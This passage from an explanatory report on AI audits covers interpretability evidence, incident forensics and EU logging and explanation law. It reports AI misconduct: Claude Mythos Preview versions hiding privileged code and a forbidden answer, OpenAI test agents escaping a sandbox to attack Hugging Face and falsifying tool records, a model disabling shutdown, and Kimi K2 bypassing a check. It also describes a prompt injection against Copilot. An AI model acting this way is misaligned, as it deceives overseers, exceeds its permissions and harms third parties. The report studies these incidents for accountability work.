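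Some of this disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to an average of 27%, compared with 42% for randomly chosen circuits, so the method does find something real. The remaining disagreement was all among the smaller circuits, which are the ones that would tell an auditor something specific. At every size below 5,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, while the circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement.

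Mahale studied one small model and one task, and says nobody has tested whether the result holds for large models. The proposed remedy would make sense for a model of any size. Before filing a statement, a company would list the defensible ways of doing the analysis, run them all, and report how many agree. Even the most lenient threshold in the study requires 80% agreement, about twice what the most common statement achieved. If a supplier gave the insurer a circuit as its explanation of the label, the insurer could reasonably ask what percentage of the analyses agreed.

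### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Evidence can also be sound but irrelevant to the case. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 7B write 600 short audit reports about 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passages and instructions stayed the same, but the evidence varied. For some reports, Qwen received only notes on the text. For others, it received readings from inside another model as that model processed the passage, such as which features were active. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in readings from a different passage.

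| Evidence | Evidence citations per report | Correctness (1–5) | Link to the passage (1–5) | Misuse of evidence (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 3.9 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 10.1 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 9.7 | 3.63 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

The auditing model cited the wrong readings almost as often as the right ones. In 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, the model seriously misused the internal evidence but was still largely correct, because it could read the passage itself. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have missed the misuse.

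Internal evidence had little chance to be useful in this task, because an auditor can find out what a law requires by reading it. The high misuse score is also partly a result of the design, which counts almost any use of a reading from the wrong passage as misuse. And the auditor was a small language model, so human experts might be more careful. Still, an insurer could easily run a similar test by putting the internal readings from another customer's claim into the file and seeing whether the auditor, human or AI, notices.

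When Yoo combined internal readings with the notes on the text, usefulness rose slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92 out of 5, but misuse also rose. The combined package contained about seven times as much evidence as the notes alone, so the improvement may have come from the quantity of evidence.

### Two acts by Claude Mythos Preview

Developers already use internal evidence when they investigate their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, was the company's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. By February 2026, Anthropic was using several of these tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes two sessions in which internal evidence affected how investigators understood what the model had done. Both sessions involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen this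 behaviour in the final version.

In the first session, the model had to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code that would run with higher privileges into a configuration file, and wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a harmless reason for the deletion, saying it would keep later file comparisons clean. While the model ran the cleanup commands, features associated with strategic manipulation were active. A tool that describes activations in words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

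An investigator who had only the comment might have accepted it, and the internal evidence is a good reason not to. But the model had also called its approach "sneaky" in its own text, so a careful reader of the whole log would have been suspicious even without the internal evidence.

In the second session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While looking into another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without mentioning where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, writing in its reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". An auditor could establish the concealment from the log alone. The internal evidence is more useful for judging whether the search was deliberate. No worrying features were active during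 the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was an accident. This counts significantly in the model's favour, provided the tools didn't miss anything.

In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses such readings, but that most of its case studies don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added. They also point out that finding that a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut had it considered it illegitimate, and a reading of activations doesn't establish that. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them.

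Steering can provide such an experiment. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, without always saying so. In Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this recognition, and most of these showed them only in the activations. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations in an earlier version, the model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions. The text of the conversations could not have revealed this effect. But only Anthropic could run the experiment, so outsiders have to trust its report of the result.

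### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin would avoid all these difficulties by not using opaque models for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. She mainly objects to explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the simple model agrees with the complex one 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and nobody knows which ones.

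Even a close imitation of a model can mislead an auditor. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model may have produced similar scores using different factors.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or number of convictions. Three short rules that use only age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a strict version of Rudin's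 proposal, that anyone who wants to use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision should first prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

The argument is convincing for COMPAS but harder to apply to the travel claim, because a doctor's letter is free text. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from structured data, and a short list of rules can't process a letter. The insurer could still follow part of the advice. The model could extract the date of each episode and quote the sentence it came from, and a written rule could compare the dates with the start of the cover. The extraction would remain opaque, but a handler could check each date against the letter in seconds, whereas checking the single label "pre-existing" means repeating the whole assessment.

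### Records, outside tests and internal access

Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that reviewers can hold an organisation to account mainly through records of its process. This approach needs no interpretability, and it works well for the travel claim, where the faults were a bad scan and perhaps a handler who didn't read the letter. But it works only if someone can check the model's contribution against something else, such as the original letter.

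Seth and Sankarapu argue that this assumption fails for hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can establish that a model has a certain ability, or that its bias stays within certain limits, but they can't establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model whose objective stays hidden during every test produces the same results as a model without one. The insurer's poor log had the same weakness, since it couldn't settle whether anyone had approved the refusal. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to rule out hidden objectives on its own.

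Casper and colleagues argue more broadly against audits that rely only on inputs and outputs. Nobody can try every possible input, so such an audit can find failures but can't rule them out. It also can't examine the parts of a system separately, for instance to distinguish the model from a filter placed after it. Explanations based only on changing the inputs are often misleading. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the developer's documents and data as well as the model's weights, which allow stronger attacks and further training to bring out hidden abilities.

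Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a useful audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces evidence of how the system behaves. They say this evidence is guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the supplier doesn't change the model between the decision and the audit.

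These positions are largely compatible, because Cen and Alur also ask when an auditor needs more. The later studies support part of Casper and colleagues' case, since gradients improved predictions in *Pando* and require internal access. The results for features and descriptions of activations are much less encouraging. Neither *Pando* nor CHIVE tested attacks or further training, which may be the better reasons to demand the weights. However, those methods test what a model might do in future, and an auditor of one refused claim needs to know what it did in May.

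### Which audit questions need model internals?

| Audit question | Best available evidence | Internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the handler approve the refusal before the letter went out? | The log | No |
| Did the insurer's rule permit the refusal? | The rule and the recorded facts | No |
| Did the missing "no" lead to the label? | Reruns with and without the word | No, but the same model must be available |
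| Does the model treat letters from one clinic differently? | Many test letters that differ only in the clinic's name | No |
| Did the customer's nationality affect the label? | Reruns with a different nationality | Usually not, though input attribution may suggest what to change |
| How did the model compute the label from the letter? | Patching and circuits | Yes, and different analysts may get different answers |
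| Did the model recognise a test without writing so? | Probes, descriptions of activations and steering | Yes |
| Does the model have an objective that it hides in tests? | Internal evidence together with tests of behaviour | Yes, and current tools can't rule it out |

An insurer with a disputed claim will mostly deal with the first five questions. The last two matter more to the developer and its regulators, because a hidden objective would affect every customer of the model.

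If a supplier offers an internal analysis of the label, the insurer can test it before relying on it. The supplier's analysts would use their account of the mechanism to predict how 20 untried edits to the letter would affect the label. Someone else would predict the effects of the same edits after reading only the letter and the label. The insurer would then run the system on the edited letters. If the two sets of predictions were equally good, the analysis would have added nothing that the insurer could use.

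## How do investigators get from records to a finding?

The auditor of the travel claim now has a log, a rule that anyone can run again, two sets of reruns and the doctor's paper letter. An investigator has to combine such evidence into a *finding*, a statement of what happened and why that somebody else could check. The work has roughly six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. The insurer stops routine deletion, copies the log, the scan and the rules in force, and asks the supplier to keep the model version available.
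2. Build a timeline. The investigator puts events in order, including earlier changes such as new labelling instructions, and corrects for clocks that disagree.
3. Join the records of different parties. The model's supplier and the mail service may hold entries that the insurer lacks, and a shared claim or request number connects them.
4. Write down rival explanations before testing any of them.
5. Test them at the points where they predict different things.
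6. State the finding, together with what remains unknown.

Investigators first preserve the records, because they may soon be deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if a customer complained after six weeks, the company's copy might already have been gone. An engineer who repairs a faulty server by wiping and reinstalling it also destroys any evidence on it that nobody has copied.

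The fourth and fifth steps keep an investigator from settling on the first plausible explanation. In the travel claim, the label could be wrong because the scanner dropped a word or because the model misread a correct text, but only in the first case would the stored text differ from the paper letter. An auditor who suspected only the model might never have asked for the letter.

### Three kinds of cause

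Ezell and colleagues provide a checklist of possible causes, adapted from safety investigations in fields such as aviation. *System factors* are choices made in building the agent, including its training data, learning method, standing instructions and the code around the model. *Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information in the particular case. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in the agent's own processing, such as missing an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a sound choice badly. Investigators identify these errors from outputs and behaviour, so the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

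| Kind of cause | Candidate in the travel claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The labelling instructions treat every earlier symptom as an earlier illness | The instructions, their change record and the exact model version |
| Contextual factor | The text that reached the model lacked a word | The stored text and the paper letter |
| Error of observation | The model overlooked a date in the letter | The full input, the model's written reasoning and reruns |
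| Error of understanding | The model took episodes of a different illness for this one | The same |
| Error of decision | The model chose a label although the letter was ambiguous | The same, plus the labels it was allowed to return |
| Error of execution | The application searched for a waiver under the wrong customer number | The arguments and results of the search |

These causes usually form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to an error, which causes the harm. Some factors can fit both categories. The scanner is part of the insurer's application, but the bad text it produced was also part of the context in which the model worked. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to find a remedy.

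The checklist also determines which records to keep. User prompts and retrieved text mainly help identify contextual factors, and change records help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning, its actions and the times of events can help with all three kinds. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the system's exact version and settings, and a log with sensitive parts removed. They recommend that the developer keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component for investigators who ask. They also want records of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

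Public information is rarely enough to reach a finding. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right problem.

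One weakness of the scheme is that it has no separate category for the people who supervise an agent. The aviation method that Ezell and colleagues describe has levels for supervision and organisational influences, which would cover a handler who approves refusals without reading the letters.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Both companies investigated. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated, working at OpenAI's offices for six days.

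Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they used. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), groups about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

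That figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The company retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. The count starts on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, so some of the actions must have been preparation. METR later found that about 700 agents took part. That averages about 25 actions per agent, which is very few for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so Hugging Face probably saw only a small part of what they did.

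The two companies linked their records on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The credentials alone showed only a possible connection, because several thieves can hold the same stolen password. Together with the server name and the account, they made coincidence unlikely.

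OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a store of software packages as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store, took it offline and preserved its contents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or recognise its significance, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The June alert had already revealed the agents' communication, so better logging alone would not have prevented the delay.

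### Two explanations of the motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with such tests.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on richer records and reached a different conclusion. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. These records suggest that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to calculate the code that would prove success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI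 had not switched on.

Both motives would lead the agents to look for datasets connected with the test, so Hugging Face's evidence could not show which one the agents had. The transcripts could, at least partly, because an agent that thinks its task is impossible has little use for a solution but a strong interest in the scorer. A model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning, but here the work that agents assigned to one another supported the same conclusion. METR still says only that this "seemed" to be the primary motive.

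### Checking the records themselves

The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR's investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that because of gaps, the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Most investigators could run the same simple test by taking entries from one record and looking for their counterparts in another. Its precision depends on the sample size. Even if all 100 messages had matched, a gap of up to about 3% would still have been plausible. The test also can't detect an agent that never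 used the board.

A harder problem was that agents had falsified some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples METR found were small and obvious. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The automated search for them missed several, and METR can't rule out subtler ones. Hash chains and signatures can't detect entries that were already false when they were recorded.

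The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

### AI systems as readers of the evidence

No team could have read all this material in a few days. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse its log and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. With the model's help, it decoded most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted material.

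METR's investigators ran analysis agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. People tried to check the work by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without long stretches of context, so the investigators often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

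The analysis agents were also biased in a subtler way. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the incident, suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

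GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, though both models could miss the same things. People could also have read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full before seeing any AI summary, to estimate how much the summaries missed.

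### What the investigations left open

Investigators established from the records which company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, that nearly all of them ran on one unreleased research model, and that they had worked together. The records also contain direct evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one agent wrote, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope," but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

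METR doesn't know why many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about a fixed period and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

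The investigators also couldn't experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but nobody could then rerun an agent with one circumstance changed, which is often the best way to test a suspected cause. A developer could avoid this conflict between containment and investigation by preparing an isolated environment for such experiments in advance.

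Some published findings had to be corrected. Fortune (2026) reports a correction clarifying that the agents had used an unsecured service that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that Hugging Face also corrected the duration of the campaign and its description of the datasets. Investigators should date each version of a finding and keep the old ones, so that people who relied on an earlier version can see what changed.

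### Model forensics

Investigators may establish what an agent did without knowing whether it meant to do harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the study of this question *model forensics*. The paper defines an act as misalignment if the AI system knew the act violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

The remedy depends on why an agent acted as it did. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. If it wanted to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the filter.

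The article lists ten alarming acts that turned out to have more ordinary causes. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had apparently taken the claims for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

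Such cases are a good reason to investigate before drawing conclusions, but they can't be used to estimate how often alarming acts are innocent, because they were chosen for the article to show that some are. An ordinary cause can still do harm. One of the ten is a model's overeagerness to finish its task, which led it to use methods the user would not have approved.

A case study of the model Kimi K2 Thinking illustrates the method. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a programming project and save the change. Old errors in the project blocked the save, and in 13% of runs the model found a way round the check instead of fixing them. The researchers compared explanations by what each one predicted:

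| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids tedious work | Fewer old errors should mean fewer workarounds | Confirmed |
| The model thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the same situation as an outsider, it should sometimes advise against fixing them | It never did |
| The model knows the developer would disapprove and hides what it did | After cheating, it should more often choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround | It never did |

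The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the last test may have failed for other reasons, such as the model recognising it as a test or not understanding what the choice of review meant.

Experiments like these work only if someone can recreate the incident. According to the article, that requires at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Live outside services are as hard to reproduce here as in any other replay.

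The Hugging Face attack looks like misalignment by the article's definition, since agents wrote that their actions were out of scope and continued. But an ordinary cause may have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. METR's agreement did not cover that question.

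### Faults that appear only across many cases

Some faults can't be found in a single record. If a model does worse work on one kind of task than on another of equal difficulty, any one poor result could pass for an ordinary failure, and investigators would have to compare many matched tasks to find the gap. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a similar point about models that try to make their work look successful. A single run may not reveal whether such a model is misleading the user or lacks the ability, but an investigator can learn more by checking whether the behaviour varies with task difficulty or the level of oversight.

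An insurer can look for patterns in the same way. If the share of illnesses labelled pre-existing rose from 12% to 18% after it installed a new scanner, it would have reason to compare the scans with the paper letters, even if each refusal looked reasonable on its own. The comparison is possible only if each record identifies the scanner and its software version, and the insurer keeps records of both paid and refused claims.

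### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the final text survives. Suppose several of an insurer's AI agents contribute to a claim summary, and someone copies it into an email without the log. The summary wrongly reports that the doctor confirmed earlier episodes, and an auditor wants to know which agent wrote that.

*Implicit execution tracing* can help if the insurer installed it beforehand. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor with access to the registered keys can detect it statistically. The auditor's software moves a window along the text, scores how well each passage fits each key, and looks for places where the best-fitting key changes.

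Nian and colleagues report that, in tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also located the passages fairly well. The overlap between the recovered passages and the true ones, measured as the length they share divided by the total length they cover together, was 0.814 to 0.843. For example, if an agent wrote tokens 1 to 100 and the method recovered tokens 11 to 110, the two passages would share 90 of 110 tokens, for an overlap of 0.82.

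When the researchers removed every agent's identity from the material, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The token-level measure counts every correctly assigned token. An agent-level measure normally counts how often the method names the right agent, so a method can assign most tokens correctly and still name the wrong one. In a 1,000-token summary, for example, the software could assign 850 tokens correctly and still get the 15 about the earlier episodes wrong.

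The agent-level result is too weak for an auditor to hold one agent responsible on that evidence alone. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored far below that, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer or that the measure requires more than a simple guess.

The method recovers the order in which agents' passages appear in the final text, but not which agents communicated. It can't repair an altered log or show whether an approval took place, and a label such as "pre-existing" is too short to carry a detectable pattern. For the faulty summary, the auditor could at best use the method to choose which agent to examine first.

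## What records and explanations does the law require, and who holds them?

An insurer that can't produce a log may have broken the law, but many AI applications have no legal logging requirement. A separate duty to give reasons to the person affected by a decision applies to a different set of cases. A company can meet one duty without meeting the other, because it can keep a complete log that the customer has no right to see, or write a clear refusal letter without keeping a log.

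### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires automatic logs only from *high-risk* systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, or AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A company that builds a system for its own use is normally both.

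As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have three purposes:

- to identify situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- to help the provider monitor the system once it is in use
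- to help the deployer monitor how it operates

The purposes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists for logging don't include explaining a decision to the person affected. The article also doesn't specify which fields to record for most systems, so the provider must decide whether something like the doctor's letter belongs in the log.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Under Article 12(3), the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could use this log to review a mistaken match. But the Act requires input data only for searches that found a match, so the log may contain nothing about a wanted person the system missed.

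None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the stated reason for the longer delay was that the technical standards and certification bodies weren't ready.

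The Act also requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for deployers. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the documentation required under that law.

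Six months is short for a legal dispute. The travel insurer refused the claim on 12 May, so under a six-month rule it could delete the log in mid-November, before a customer who sued the following spring could obtain it. If customers normally have years to contest a refusal, the insurer could hardly argue that six months suits the system's purpose, but the Act lets the company make that judgement in the first instance.

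Both articles also require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the only copy of the full prompts and outputs is with a model supplier that is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, these articles don't require anyone to keep it.

A written retention policy may not be enough either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The insurer could test this by asking a colleague to retrieve a six-month-old claim.

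### Two draft standards for logging

Two draft technical standards are meant to supply the details that Article 12 leaves out. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* presents the European draft, prEN 18229-1, as a general standard for logging in AI systems. That draft refers to the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

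Neither standard was finished in mid-2026. The European draft went to national standards bodies for comments and a vote on 28 May. Smith reported in early June that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its version of the international one two weeks later, about six months before the first AI Act deadline.

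A published standard gains legal weight only after the European Commission reviews it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission has a reference to the standard published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

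The European standards bodies also shortened their procedure in October 2025, so they can skip the final vote on an AI standard if the first vote is positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then leave comments from the first round for the next version. If this happens with prEN 18229-1, a missing field that a reviewer points out now may not be added until the second edition.

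The most important passage for an auditor in the European draft is a note on traceability. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Neither check requires an explanation of the model's computation.

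Suppose the travel assistant were a high-risk system. On 12 May, the approved version ran and assessed a travel claim, as intended. A log proving this would satisfy the definition, even though the scanner had dropped a word and the refusal was wrong. The definition is useful to an inspector checking whether the product in use is the one the provider assessed, but much less useful to the customer.

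Other parts of the draft could help the customer more. The provider must consider which hazardous situations could arise and log events that help analyse them. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when it is economic. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a missing approval could belong in the log. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for the logs to last until someone can identify the harm and its source. A wrongly refused payment is usually reversible, so this rule might not help with the travel claim.

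The international draft focuses more on what the log contains. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists error codes, failed operations, retries, escalations, times and component identifiers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) defines auditability as the ability to collect the necessary evidence and make it available for an audit, so a record that a supplier refuses to release would presumably not meet the definition. According to VDE, third parties may see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A refused customer would probably be a third party, and the draft has no separate heading for people affected by a decision.

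Besides logs, the Act requires a provider to file technical documentation, which Mahale quotes as including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". "General logic" seems to refer more naturally to a description of the steps, the rules and the model's task, which the company can check against its own records. A company might file a circuit as its explanation instead, but Mahale found circuit evidence too unstable for that.

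### A right to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems in the critical infrastructure category. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

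A company can provide both from good records of the application. For a decision like the refused claim, the label, the rule, the missing waiver and the handler's approval would be enough, without an account of how the network arrived at the label.

The law is less clear about how much detail the person can demand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must allow people to challenge the decision effectively. By that test, the customer would need to know which words in the letter the insurer relied on, because only then could they notice that "no" was missing. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly says that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court.

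The start date of the Article 86 right to an explanation is uncertain. Before the Omnibus, it was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the published list of changed dates doesn't mention Article 86 separately. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the obligations for Annex III systems don't begin until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until then.

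Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. The most important such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. But the GDPR's right generally concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 requires only that the deployer used the system's output. A decision that a person genuinely reviewed can therefore fall under Article 86 and outside the GDPR's rule.

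### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian courts needed to know what Article 15 entitled her to learn.

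The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because most people couldn't use either to understand the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

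The words "actually applied" link the duty to explain to the duty to keep records. A company needs a record to establish what it did with one person's data, because a manual describes only its usual procedure. If the travel insurer had lost its log, it could tell the customer what normally happens to a doctor's letter, but not which text the model received.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that the information was a trade secret, but the Court didn't accept this as a general reason to refuse. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure in every case. The person may still have to start a legal procedure to learn anything.

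### Refused credit in the United States

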